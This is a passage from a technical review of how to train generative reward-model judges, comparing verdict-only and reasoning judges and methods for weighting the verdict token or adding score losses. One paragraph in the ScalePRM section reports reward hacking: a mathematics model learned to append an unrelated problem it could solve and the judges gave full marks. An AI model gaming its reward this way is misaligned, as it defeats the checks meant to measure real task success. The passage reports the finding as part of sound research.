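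STaR-DPO's three-point lead on RewardBench is also less secure than it looks. It comes mainly from the safety section, where STaR-DPO scored 91.0%, while the verdict-only judge was about as good on the other sections. Voting over 32 rationales added 3.8 points on RewardBench over using a single one. If that gain applies to STaR-DPO, it would score about 78.1% with a single rationale, slightly below the verdict-only judge.

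The results on UltraInteract make a stronger case for reasoning. In distribution, the reward models that give no reasoning reached about 94%, and STaR-DPO reached 90.2%. On the reasoning section of RewardBench, however, STaR-DPO scored 87.2%, while the verdict-only judge scored 70.8%, below the 76.6% of the untrained judge with reasoning. Voting added 4.9 points here, far too few to explain the 16-point gap between the two trained judges. STaR-DPO also fell below the untrained judge on the other sections of RewardBench, but by a smaller margin, scoring 75.0% against 78.0%.

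The source of the rationales mattered as much as having them. When another model wrote the rationales after being shown the right verdict, SFT matched STaR-DPO in distribution but did worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. Training only on rationales by GPT-4, a much stronger model, gave 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, both below the untrained judge. A judge trained first on GPT-4's rationales and then for two rounds on its own reached 71.7% and 78.3%, the best RewardBench result of any SFT variant. Mahan and colleagues suspect that a judge can learn another model's rationales on familiar questions but writes different ones on new questions, where what it learned about giving verdicts no longer fits.

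That can't be a general rule, because Zhang and colleagues also trained their judges on another model's rationales, and those judges did well on much harder problems. The judges were checking solutions to mathematics problems, and rationales by different writers are probably more alike for that task than for comparing two chat answers.

### Step labels with and without reasoning

A judge can also mark which steps of a solution are right without explaining why. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained three judges. The first gives only the final verdict, the second marks each step as correct or incorrect before the final verdict, and the third also writes a rationale for each step.

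The researchers had a model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and had a larger model check the solutions. The labels for their best judges came from a majority vote on each step across 16 independent checks of the solution. One check that agreed with the majority on every step became the training example. All three judges started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, and each data set contained about 63,000 examples.

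The first test was ProcessBench, in which the judge has to find the earliest wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on those without. The verdict-only judge isn't included because it can't identify a step.

| How the training labels were made | Step labels only | Step labels with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
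| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, then critique and revision | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 checks, vote on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the final verdict, then critique and revision | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| 16 checks, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One check with the correct answer in view | 66.4 | 63.2 |

The judge without reasoning has the higher average in all six rows, by 1.6 to 4.1 points. Some individual scores favor the reasoning judge. With the best labels, for example, it leads 70.3 to 67.9 on the problems from MATH. Still, adding rationales to good labels did not help overall. The imbalance in the SFT loss may be part of the cause, since the step labels make up nearly the whole target without rationales but only a few tokens among hundreds with them. Rahman and colleagues did not vary the weights, so the experiment can't show whether a heavier weight on the labels would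 have closed the gap.

When the judges then supplied the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by reinforcement learning, their order reversed. The model's average score across MATH-500 and two years of the AIME competition was 41.1% with the reasoning judge, 34.0% with the step-label judge, 33.5% with the verdict-only judge and 29.7% with random rewards.

In the paper's results, the first two judges differ by about 3 points on the same three tests with one answer per problem, and by about 7 points when scores are averaged over 16 answers. The average is more reliable because each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so with one answer per problem, a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points.

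Rahman and colleagues attribute the result to the richer feedback in the rationales, but the mathematics model never receives them. Its reward in this comparison is 1 or 0, depending on the final verdict and a format check, so the rationales can only have helped by making the verdicts more useful. ProcessBench doesn't measure that usefulness, because it scores the location of the first error. Reasoning may also have helped because the solutions move away from those the judge trained on during reinforcement learning, which would fit the out-of-distribution results of Mahan and colleagues.

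Reasoning did not make the judge harder to exploit, however. Without the format check, the mathematics model learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the judge gave full marks for that solution. The reasoning and step-label judges were giving the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps, while the verdict-only judge did not do so until about step 400.

### Subjects other than mathematics

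Apart from the general-purpose preference data, nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four types of judge on mathematics and on 14 subjects, including law and health. Two were classifiers and two were generative judges that wrote a rationale, with one of each kind judging the whole solution and the other judging each step. The study has no generative judge trained on the verdict alone, but the classifiers are a reasonable stand-in, since Zhang and colleagues found that such a judge performed about as well as a classifier.

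In mathematics, both generative judges selected better answers than the classifiers, with the whole-solution judge slightly ahead. Across the 14 subjects, the whole-solution judge with reasoning was the best overall, with no notable loss in any subject. The step-by-step judge with reasoning was not competitive there, even against classifiers that write nothing, so whether reasoning helped across these subjects depended on whether the judge assessed whole solutions or individual steps.

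When a judge checks a solution step by step, its errors accumulate as the solution gets longer. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps and its errors are independent, it accepts a correct solution of 10 steps 82% of the time and one of 30 steps only 55% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove a more general version for the case where the probability that a solution is right is the product of $T$ step probabilities. The error in the logarithm of that probability is then a sum of $T$ step errors, and under their assumptions the expected square of this error grows at least in proportion to $T$. Their bound for whole-solution judges doesn't depend on $T$, but this follows from their assumption that the noise in such a judge doesn't grow with length.

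The proof also assumes that if the final answer is correct, every step is correct. But models sometimes make a mistake and correct it later. Such solutions made up 15.3% of the ProcessBench cases, and the judges that stop at the first error did particularly badly on them.

The filter on the training rationales added to the problem. It kept a whole-solution rationale if the verdict was right, but kept a step-by-step rationale only if it agreed with the label at every step up to the first error. Long solutions offer more chances to disagree, so the filter removed many of them from the step-by-step data. It left 171,780 whole-solution rationales and 94,156 step-by-step ones. The remaining step-by-step data was skewed towards short solutions, unlike the test questions, and the step-by-step judge lost most in the subjects where this skew was largest. A developer can check for this before training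 by comparing solution lengths before and after filtering.

Reasoning also made the judges less dependent on large data sets. When Lee and colleagues trained each judge on one subject instead of all 14 and tested it on that subject, the classifiers lost a lot of accuracy, while the generative judges lost little and sometimes gained.

### Training on both formats

A developer can also put both formats in one data set, with a different instruction for each. The judge then learns to give its verdict immediately under one instruction and to reason first under the other.

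The argument for including verdict-only examples is that the judge learns almost nothing from the verdict label when the rationale before it already gives the verdict away. Without the rationale, the label trains the judge to predict the verdict directly from the question and answer. Because both formats train the same parameters, this may also improve the judge's rationales. But the judge may also learn shortcuts from the bare labels, such as a preference for longer answers, and then write rationales that fit them.

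None of the four comparisons trained a judge on this mixture. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who mixed solving with judging and found that it helped in moderation but did harm in excess. The proportions need care here too. With equal numbers of both kinds of example and 300-token rationales, the verdict-only examples supply one target token in every 302. They will have hardly any effect if the loss averages over all tokens in a batch, but averaging within each example first gives the two formats equal weight.

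### Which to choose

A verdict-only judge is better when labels are plentiful, the answers it will judge resemble its training data, and speed or cost matters. On UltraFeedback, it matched the best reasoning judge on in-distribution data, and on UltraInteract, judges without reasoning did better. It needs no rationales, so there is no risk of training on bad ones. If the task is to locate errors and good step labels exist, the ProcessBench results suggest training on step labels without explanations, although Lee and colleagues warn against step-by-step judges for long solutions or noisy labels.

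Training on reasoning as well as the verdict is worthwhile when the judge will be used on unfamiliar questions, when labelled data are scarce, or when errors can be found only by working through the solution. For mixed subjects, the best-supported design is a rationale about the whole solution followed by one verdict. But the rationales have to suit the judge. In Mahan and colleagues' experiments, SFT on the judge's own correct rationales made little difference, and SFT on GPT-4's rationales made the judge worse. A developer who can only do plain SFT on someone else's rationales may therefore do no better than with bare labels.

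A reasoning judge takes much more compute to run than a verdict-only judge. A verdict-only judge reads the question and the answer and produces one token. A judge that writes 32 rationales of 300 tokens produces 9,600 tokens for each answer, and about 154,000 to choose the best of 16. On MATH, the reasoning judge of Zhang and colleagues matched the classifier's best-of-32 result with five candidate solutions, 6.4 times fewer. Each of the five needed 32 rationales, so the judge wrote 160 rationales to save 27 solutions. If a rationale is about as long as a solution, the classifier reached the same accuracy with less compute.

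Fewer rationales may be enough. On college mathematics, even one rationale could put the reasoning judge ahead of the classifier. An undecided developer can train the verdict-only judge first, since that takes few resources, and compare it on unfamiliar questions with the untrained model prompted to reason. If the untrained model does better, as it did when the judge was trained on UltraInteract, the judge has learned too narrow a skill from the labels alone, and rationales are worth collecting.

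## Raising the weight of the verdict token

A developer can increase the verdict's weight in the loss without changing the judge's training text. Researchers have done this for a safety classifier, a legal model, a detector of errors in financial answers and a general-purpose judge. One design gives the verdict token twice the weight of a reasoning token, and another gives it several hundred times the weight.

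### Separate averages in a safety classifier

The largest gains over standard SFT come from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. Its classifier, Arbiter, argues both sides of whether a prompt is safe, deliberates and names a winner, then writes a label and quotes the words that make an unsafe prompt unsafe. The reasoning is short, with limits of 24 tokens for each argument and 40 for the deliberation. With the chosen weights, the loss is

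$$L = 0.1\,L_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{winner}} + 1.0\,L_{\text{label}} + 1.0\,L_{\text{explanation}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{alignment}}$$

Every term except the last is averaged over the tokens in its own part. With 88 reasoning tokens and a one-token label, the label counts 880 times as much as a single reasoning token.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on three collections of labelled prompts (AEGIS2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat) and tested every resulting model on all three. They scored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe prompts that the model flags). The table shows averages of the published scores.

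| Target text | Loss | Same collection (3 tests) | Other collections (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Standard SFT | 84.4 | 75.3 |
| One line of reasoning | Standard SFT | 74.5 | 67.3 |
| One line of reasoning | Separate averages | 86.4 | 75.1 |
| Arguments for both sides | Standard SFT | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Arguments for both sides | Separate averages | 86.0 | 76.8 |

With standard SFT, a classifier that learned to reason did much worse than one that learned only the final output. The worst case was the model trained on ToxicChat with one line of reasoning, scoring 52.6 on ToxicChat's own test. With separate averages, it scored 83.3.

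Separate averages made up for the performance lost by adding reasoning, but brought little further improvement. The full design beats the classifier without reasoning by less than two points and takes 0.66 seconds per prompt instead of 0.07. This lead may not even come from the reasoning. The classifier without reasoning used standard SFT, and its target also contains formatting and quoted words that outnumber the label, so it might have improved with separate averages too.

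The alignment term, which standard SFT lacks, explains little of the gain. Without it, the classifier averages 86.7 on the same collection and 75.3 on the others, still well above standard SFT.

The effect may be so large because of how the researchers made the reasoning. The base model wrote it without seeing the label, and the researchers then set the winner token to match the label. The reasoning can therefore contradict the label, so the classifier can't rely on copying the verdict from it. This keeps the verdict loss high enough for a heavier weight to matter. If a filter has removed all the contradictory reasoning, the verdict is easier to predict, and the same weight would probably have less effect.

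The exact weights had little effect on the score. On the AEGIS2.0 development set, the chosen weights gave an F1 of 87.9, and setting all six to 1.0 gave 88.1. Changing one weight at a time between 0.05 and 1.0 gave scores from 87.0 to 88.7. However, because all these settings keep the separate averages, a one-token label counts 88 times as much as a reasoning token even with every weight at 1.0. The test therefore shows that scores vary little among settings far from standard SFT, but it doesn't show how much weight the label needs before scores start to improve.

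The verdict also appears twice in Arbiter's output, as the winner and as the label, so lowering the weight on one leaves the weight on the other unchanged. The three lowest scores all came from lowering the winner's weight. This fits the winner's role, because the verdict is already set when Arbiter writes the final label, which repeated the winner in 99.5% of 200 test examples.

### Legal answers of different lengths

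Hu and colleagues compared separate averages with a simpler remedy, which multiplies the loss of every answer token by a fixed number $k$:

$$L_k = \frac{L_R + k\,L_V}{T + kV}$$

Their model answers legal questions rather than grading answers. Its answer, $V$ tokens long, can contain a criminal charge, a prison term or the relevant statutes, so it is usually much longer than a single verdict token. They trained Qwen3-8B on judicial documents with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They kept a piece of reasoning only if Qwen3-8B, before this training, could reach the right answer from it within a set number of attempts.

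The reasoning is on average four times as long as the answer, so they set $k$ to 4. The scores below are averages on ChJGBench, a benchmark of 3,462 real Chinese cases. The middle column gives the answer's share of the total weight when the reasoning is exactly four times as long.

| Training | Answer's share of the weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.6406 |
| Standard SFT | 20% | 0.7399 |
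| Fourfold answer weight | 50% | 0.7428 |
| Separate averages, λ = 0.75 | 25% | 0.7612 |
| Separate averages, λ = 0.50 | 50% | 0.7667 |
| Separate averages, λ = 0.25 | 75% | 0.7629 |

The average balance can't explain these results. The fourfold weight and λ = 0.50 both divide the weight equally in an example of average proportions, yet their scores differ by 0.0239. Moving from standard SFT to λ = 0.75 barely changes the average balance but raises the score by 0.0213.

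Hu and colleagues point out that a fixed multiplier can't adapt to differences in how long the reasoning is relative to the answer. Suppose the reasoning is 40 times as long as the answer, as it might be when the answer is only a charge. The answer then gets 2.4% of the weight under standard SFT, 9.1% with the fourfold multiplier, and 25% with separate averages at λ = 0.75. Separate averages make the biggest difference for examples with short answers, and most of the gain may come from those examples.

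A judge's verdict always has the same length, and only the length of its rationale varies. Dividing the rationale loss by the average length in the data set avoids the bias towards short rationales and still gives every verdict the same weight. With the fixed multiplier of Hu and colleagues, the answer gets less weight as the reasoning gets longer, because the divisor grows with the reasoning.

The benefit of the separate averages also shrank, from 0.0268 to 0.0099, when reinforcement learning followed SFT. After both stages, the model from separate averages scored 0.7786 and the model from standard SFT scored 0.7687. The main rewards in the second stage measured the quality of the answers, which probably made up for much of the weak signal in SFT. Developers who plan to add this stage to a judge's training have less reason to search for the perfect weight.

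### When the verdict comes before the reasoning

Agand (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector*, trained a three-billion-parameter judge, the VeNRA Sentinel, to check answers about company filings. It reads the question, the source text, the program that computed the answer and the answer itself. Its verdict is "Found" if the evidence supports the answer, "Fake" if it doesn't, and "General" if the answer is common financial knowledge. During training the verdict comes first and an analysis follows, which reverses the usual order. The chain rule then gives

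$$\log p_\theta(v, z \mid x) = \log p_\theta(v \mid x) + \log p_\theta(z \mid x, v)$$

The judge predicts the verdict from the input alone and then writes an analysis that fits it. But the judge can stop after one token. It took a median of 143 milliseconds per verdict this way, compared with 4,093 milliseconds when it first wrote up to 150 tokens of reasoning.

A verdict-first judge is essentially a verdict-only judge with an additional training task, writing the analysis. This task can help the verdict during training, since both use the same parameters. Agand calls the analysis a "Gradient Tether" and argues that it forces the model's internal state at the verdict to contain the reasons for the decision. But the analysis doesn't force this, because the model can also draw on the source text directly when it writes the analysis.

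The effect of a heavier weight also depends on whether the verdict comes before or after the rationale. A clear rationale before the verdict leaves little error for the weight to multiply. If the verdict comes first, the judge has no rationale to draw on, so its verdict loss stays high for longer and a large weight multiplies some very large errors.

Agand's analyses are about 150 tokens long, so the verdict has less than 0.7% of the weight under standard SFT. Validation loss fell quickly in this training, but the judge mostly answered "Found" and added a fluent, generic analysis. Its results were close to random on pairs of a correct answer and a sabotaged copy.

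Agand then multiplied the loss of the verdict token by 50. With 150 tokens of analysis, this corresponds to a λ of 150/(150 + 50), or 0.75, so the analysis still has most of the weight. Agand also reports that models reasoning without a length limit wrote a median of 278.5 tokens before their verdict, which would raise λ to about 0.85.

Training nevertheless became unstable. The gradients grew enormously, and within a single step the judge went from always answering "Fake" to always answering "Found". The 50-to-1 ratio probably did not cause this by itself, because Arbiter's ratio was far higher and its scores varied little between runs.

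A larger overall loss scale is not a sufficient explanation either. Agand's loss divides by the sum of the weights, which keeps the total weight constant, although the verdict token's weight still rises from 1/151 to 1/4. Agand also used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so a constant factor on the whole loss largely cancels out, though sudden changes in that factor do not.

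The trouble more likely came from putting a quarter of the weight on one token per example. If a batch contains mostly "Fake" labels, nearly all the verdict gradients push the same way. Arbiter averaged each update over 256 examples and predicted its verdict after reasoning, so one-sided updates were less likely. Rerunning Agand's training with the same ratio but larger batches or a lower learning rate would test this explanation.

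To stabilise training, Agand capped the loss of each token:

$$\ell_{\text{capped}} = \min(w\,\ell,\; 5\,w_{\max})$$

With a maximum weight of 50, the cap is 250. A verdict's weighted loss exceeds the cap when its unweighted loss is above 5, meaning the judge gives the correct verdict a probability below 0.67%. Above the cap, the loss is constant and its gradient is zero, so the judge learns nothing from the verdicts on which it is most confidently wrong. Gradient clipping is a gentler alternative because it shrinks an update that is too large but keeps every example in it.

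Agand at first gave all three verdicts the same weight, and the judge began to answer "General" far too often, so Agand reduced the weight of "General" to 10. Unlike a single weight for all verdicts, unequal weights bias the predictions of even an ideal judge. For example, if an answer is equally likely to be "General" or "Fake", and "Fake" has a weight of 50, the ideal judge gives "General" a probability of 10/60, or 17%.

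The finished judge classified both answers correctly in 93.0% of the pairs, compared with 5.3% for the untrained model. It accepted 81.5% of the correct answers, while the untrained model accepted 97.5% because it accepted almost everything. This comparison combines the effects of the training data, the choice of verdict words, the weights and the cap, so it doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

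### A policy-gradient term at the verdict

In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) changed the loss on the verdict of a general-purpose judge. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write several judgments for each comparison and kept those with the correct verdict. They then trained smaller models on these judgments and other data, adding a policy-gradient term to the SFT loss. Policy gradients, a form of reinforcement learning, raise the probability of a text in proportion to its reward, which here is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

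In the standard derivation, the reward affects every token that the model wrote, including the rationale. Zhang, Cao and colleagues keep only the verdict token, because the reward depends only on the verdict. But the rationale influences which verdict the judge gives, so their simplification leaves out the part that would teach the judge to write better rationales. The remaining term is

$$L_{\text{PG}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\log p_\theta(v^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

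where $v^*$ is the correct verdict and $z$ is a rationale that passed the filter. SFT on the same judgments already contains this term. Adding it gives $L_R + 2L_V$, which doubles the weight of the verdict. For a 300-token rationale λ is then 0.993, almost the same as in maximum likelihood.

The researchers therefore also tried three other loss functions for the verdict. Let $\Delta$ be the log-probability of the correct verdict minus that of the wrong one. The first, borrowed from DPO, is $-\log\sigma(0.1\Delta)$. The second divides the log-probabilities by a temperature of 5 before computing the cross-entropy. The third is a margin loss, $\max(0, 10 - \Delta)$, applied to the ten highest logits at the verdict position.

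The next table compares the four losses. The push is the size of the gradient on the correct verdict's logit, calculated assuming the two verdicts' probabilities sum to 1. The score is the 7-billion-parameter judge's average on four benchmarks.

| Loss on the verdict | Push when the correct verdict has probability 0.5 | Push at probability 0.99 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.01 | 69.90 |
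| DPO-style | 0.05 | 0.04 | 69.53 |
| Temperature | 0.10 | 0.06 | 69.97 |
| Margin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 72.11 |

Only the margin loss made a clear difference. It also has the largest gradient, which stays constant until the correct verdict is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one. The cross-entropy gradient falls nearly to zero long before that. The DPO-style and temperature losses start with smaller gradients than cross-entropy, so they reduce the verdict's influence early in training.

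These results fit the idea that the verdict needs a stronger signal, but the ablation has no run that only raises the weight of ordinary cross-entropy, so the benefit could come from the signal's strength or its persistence. The gain was also uneven, with the RMB benchmark rising from 68.13 to 73.90, about two thirds of the total gain, and the other three rising by 0.3 to 1.5 points. The margin loss drives the verdict's probability towards 0 or 1, which is a drawback for developers who use that probability as a score.

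Other methods set a token's weight without regard to its place in the text. *VCORE* finds weights for reasoning tokens by solving a constrained optimisation problem. Dynamic Fine-Tuning multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives that token. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a judge that checks user inputs against policies supplied at run time. Reinforcement learning followed, so the judge's final scores don't isolate the effect of the loss. Unlike a heavier verdict weight, Dynamic Fine-Tuning weakens the correction when the model is confidently wrong. If the correct verdict has a probability of 0.01, the push towards it falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. This limits the damage from wrong labels but also discards most of the signal from correct labels on hard examples. A developer could use Dynamic Fine-Tuning on the rationale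 and keep ordinary cross-entropy for the verdict.

### How to choose the weight

No experiment has established a best weight for judges, so a developer has to search for one. The procedure below is a practical interpretation of the results above, not a published method.

The developer starts with an ordinary SFT judge and checks where its errors come from. The developer gives the judge held-out questions with their reference rationales and measures how often it reaches the right verdict, then repeats the test with rationales the judge writes itself. If the verdicts are nearly perfect with the reference rationales but poor with the judge's own, the rationales are causing the errors, and a heavier weight on the verdict token will help little. If the verdicts are often wrong even after a good rationale, a heavier weight is worth trying. For a judge that gives its verdict first, it is enough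 to measure the accuracy of the first token.

A reasonable starting value is λ = 0.5, with the rationale loss divided by the average rationale length in the training set. This was the best of the three values Hu and colleagues tried, and *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* reports that averaging the two losses separately and weighting them equally worked as well as its chosen weights. A verdict-first judge should start with a much lower verdict weight, perhaps 10 times that of a reasoning token, because its verdict errors are larger and Agand had problems at 50 times.

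The developer can then test multipliers between 1 and 300, using the same data and number of steps for each. The multiplier of 1 is needed as a baseline to tell whether weighting helped. Repeating the most promising runs with a lower learning rate is worthwhile, since a high weight can fail just because the steps are too large. Batches should contain at least about a hundred examples, since each example contributes only one verdict token. Gradient clipping is safer than a cap on the loss.

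The total loss is a poor guide during these runs, as Agand's low validation loss showed. The following measurements on held-out data are more useful:

- the average verdict loss and the average rationale loss, separately
- the accuracy of the verdicts that follow the judge's own rationales
- the share of each verdict among all verdicts, which reveals swings like Agand's
- the average length of the rationales that the judge writes
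- the share of verdicts that contradict the rationale before them.

The log should also include the size of the gradient before clipping. The last item on the list matters because a low reasoning weight may loosen the connection between rationale and verdict. Two people read 200 of Arbiter's outputs and found that the rationale agreed with the verdict in only about 85% of them. They didn't assess a version trained with standard SFT, so it is unclear whether the weights caused the mismatches.

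The developer can stop training when the judge's accuracy with rationales it writes itself has not improved for several evaluations in a row, and then keep the best checkpoint. If the held-out verdict loss rises while accuracy stays level, the judge is becoming overconfident, and more training will make its probabilities less reliable even if its decisions don't change.

The search can stop once neighbouring weights give results too close to tell apart. On 1,000 test examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a half-point lead for one weight is weak evidence that it is better. Repeating the leading settings with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. Among settings that perform equally well, the smallest verdict weight is the safest choice, because it leaves the most supervision for the rationales.

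## Using a separate loss for the score

Raising the weight of the verdict token leaves the verdict under the same loss as the reasoning, cross-entropy. A judge can also learn its rationale with cross-entropy and its score with a loss made for scores, such as the Bradley–Terry loss or squared error. With $L_S$ for the loss on the score, the objective is

$$L = w_R L_R + w_S L_S$$

Combining a score loss with a text loss predates generative judges. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues introduced GSM8K and trained a model on it to predict whether a solution was correct, while still training the same model to write solutions. They added the two losses unweighted, which worked better than the verifier loss alone. The training text contained solutions but no assessments of them, so it taught the model to solve problems, much as Zhang and colleagues' extra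 solving data did later.

### A score head that reads the rationale

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, gave a language model two output layers. One writes a critique, their word for a rationale. The other, the reward head, turns the model's internal state after the critique into a single number, so the judge needs no verdict token. For a chosen answer $y_c$ with critique $z_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ with critique $z_r$, the loss is

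$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_c, z_c) - s_\theta(x, y_r, z_r)\big) + w_R\big(L_R(z_c) + L_R(z_r)\big)$$

Keeping the text loss is meant to prevent the judge from forgetting how to write critiques and from overfitting to producing only scores.

On RewardBench, these judges beat Bradley–Terry models without critiques by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 at 70 billion. The advantage was smaller when the judges picked the best of 16 answers to each prompt in ArenaHard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests. The win rate of the selected answers rose by 1.84 and 0.89 points, respectively.

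A reward head can give a sensible score after a bad critique. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The correct answer is −2, and the rejected answer is −1. The smaller judge's critique of the rejected answer describes −1 as the only valid solution, but its reward head scores that answer at −0.0149 and the correct one at 0.0027. The reward head reads an internal state that also carries information about the question and the answer, so the score need not agree with the critique. The ranking is correct, but under the Bradley–Terry model the gap of 0.0176 means only a 50.4% probability that the correct answer is better.

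### Squared error for scores on a scale

Many judges rate a single answer from 1 to 5. Cross-entropy treats the five scores as unrelated labels, so if the correct score is 4, a judge pays the same penalty for leaning towards 5 as for leaning towards 1. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, use the judge's expected score instead, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities:

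$$\hat{y} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p_\theta(k \mid x, z)$$

With $y^*$ for the correct score, their loss is

$$L = L_R + L_V + w_S\,(\hat{y} - y^*)^2$$

The score token therefore has two losses, cross-entropy and squared error. (Chiang and colleagues write λ for $w_S$, but here λ remains the weight of the reasoning.)

Suppose the correct score is 4, and a judge gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4. Its expected score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4, so the squared error is 0.16. If the judge instead gives the 0.4 to "1", the expected score drops to 2.8 and the squared error rises to 1.44. The table also includes a judge that is confidently wrong. As before, the push is the size of the gradient on the logit of the correct score, with $w_S$ set to 1.

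| Probabilities | Expected score | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Push from cross-entropy | Push from squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on "4", 0.4 on "5" | 4.4 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 on "4", 0.4 on "1" | 2.8 | 0.51 | 1.44 | 0.40 | 1.73 |
| 0.01 on "4", 0.99 on "1" | 1.03 | 4.61 | 8.82 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

Squared error corrects the distant mistake nine times as strongly as the near miss. But its gradient is proportional to the probability of the correct score, so it nearly disappears in the last row, where correction is most needed. Cross-entropy still has a large gradient there. It also penalizes a judge that splits its probability equally between "3" and "5", which squared error misses because the expected score is exactly 4. These are good reasons to keep both losses on the score.

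Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 100,000 answers for which GPT-4 had written rationales and scores. They measured the Pearson correlation (1 is perfect linear agreement) between the judge's scores and the reference scores, and averaged it over four test sets. For some judges they used the written score, and for others the expected score.

| Loss | Rationales in training | Score reported | Average correlation |
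|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | Written | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4's | Written | 0.557 |
| Squared error | None | Expected | 0.623 |
| Both | GPT-4's | Expected | 0.556 |
| Cross-entropy | Self-generated | Written | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | Self-generated | Expected | 0.617 |
| Both (TRACT) | Self-generated | Expected | 0.650 |

The last three rows suggest that TRACT's lead of 0.093 over ordinary SFT with GPT-4's rationales overstates the benefit of the new loss. With the same self-generated rationales and plain cross-entropy, reporting the expected score instead of the written one adds 0.096. Training with squared error adds another 0.033. Part of the first gain may come from removing noise, because the judges sampled their output, which makes a written score a random draw from their probabilities. A developer with an existing cross-entropy judge can get the larger gain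 without retraining.

TRACT also leads squared error without rationales by only 0.027. The two score 0.931 and 0.932 on the test set closest to the training data, so TRACT's advantage comes entirely from the other three test sets. This agrees with the preference experiments of Mahan and colleagues, where reasoning helped mainly on unfamiliar questions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, TRACT again ranked first and squared error without rationales second.

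### Whose rationales the score learns from

When Chiang and colleagues trained the judge with both losses on GPT-4's rationales, the correlation was 0.094 lower than with the judge's own rationales and 0.067 lower than with none. When training included squared error, rationales helped only if they resembled those the judge would write itself.

TRACT gets such rationales in two stages. The first stage trains a judge on GPT-4's rationales and scores. This judge then writes a new rationale and score for every training example, and TRACT replaces the judge's score with the original label. The second stage starts again from the base model and trains it on these new texts.

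They also measured the mismatch directly on the training examples. After the first stage, the judge's root mean squared error was 0.12 points when it read GPT-4's rationale and 0.63 when it read its own. It had learned to take the score from GPT-4's text but not from its own. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 with either the training rationales or new ones.

A likely explanation for the improvement is that GPT-4 wrote each rationale to fit its score, so the score is easy to read off, while the first-stage judge's rationales sometimes point to a score that differs from the label. The second-stage judge therefore has to check the first-stage judge's rationales against the answer. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* also trained on reasoning that could contradict the label. Better writing does not explain the improvement, because GPT-4 rated 200 rationales of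 each kind and gave its own a higher average, 4.78 out of 5 compared with 4.50 for the first-stage judge's.

Ankner and colleagues had already found much the same with a Bradley–Terry loss. They first trained the language model to imitate critiques by Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, then replaced those critiques with the model's own before training the reward head. Without the replacement, accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points at 8 billion parameters and by 3.03 at 70 billion. The drop at 8 billion was larger than the 4.65 points the model had gained from critiques. In best-of-16 selection, the drop was larger than the gain at both sizes, 3.31 points against 1.84 at 8 billion and 1.56 against 0.89 at 70 billion, so an ordinary reward model would have done better there than one trained only on the large model's critiques.

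The mismatch does not arise if the same outside model writes the critiques in training and in use. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) adds such critiques to a reward model's input, so the model needs no text loss. How well this works depends on the critic. With LLaMA-7B as the base, accuracy on the reasoning section of RewardBench was 54.5% without critiques, 75.0% with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo and 43.1% with critiques by a small chat model. The developer also has to run the critic for every answer the reward model scores.

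### How long to train on each loss

Text and scores may need different amounts of training. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, argue that a judge benefits from studying varied critiques, while a reward model often overfits if it trains for more than one round. Their method, Critic-RM, therefore changes the weight of the text during training:

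$$L = \lambda(t)\, L_R + \big(1-\lambda(t)\big)\, L_S$$

Training lasts two epochs, or passes through the data. In the first, λ stays at 1, and the judge learns only to write critiques. In the second, λ falls linearly from 1 to 0.1, shifting most of the weight to the Bradley–Terry loss. Over both epochs, the text loss gets the equivalent of 1.55 epochs at full weight, and the score loss gets 0.45.

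Yu and colleagues derive the two terms from the marginal likelihood of the preference label. Summing over all possible critiques is impossible, so they minimise an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. This bound is the sum of a loss on the score given the critiques and a loss on the critiques, each with a weight of 1. The derivation does not support a schedule that changes these weights during training, so any such schedule has to be justified by experiments.

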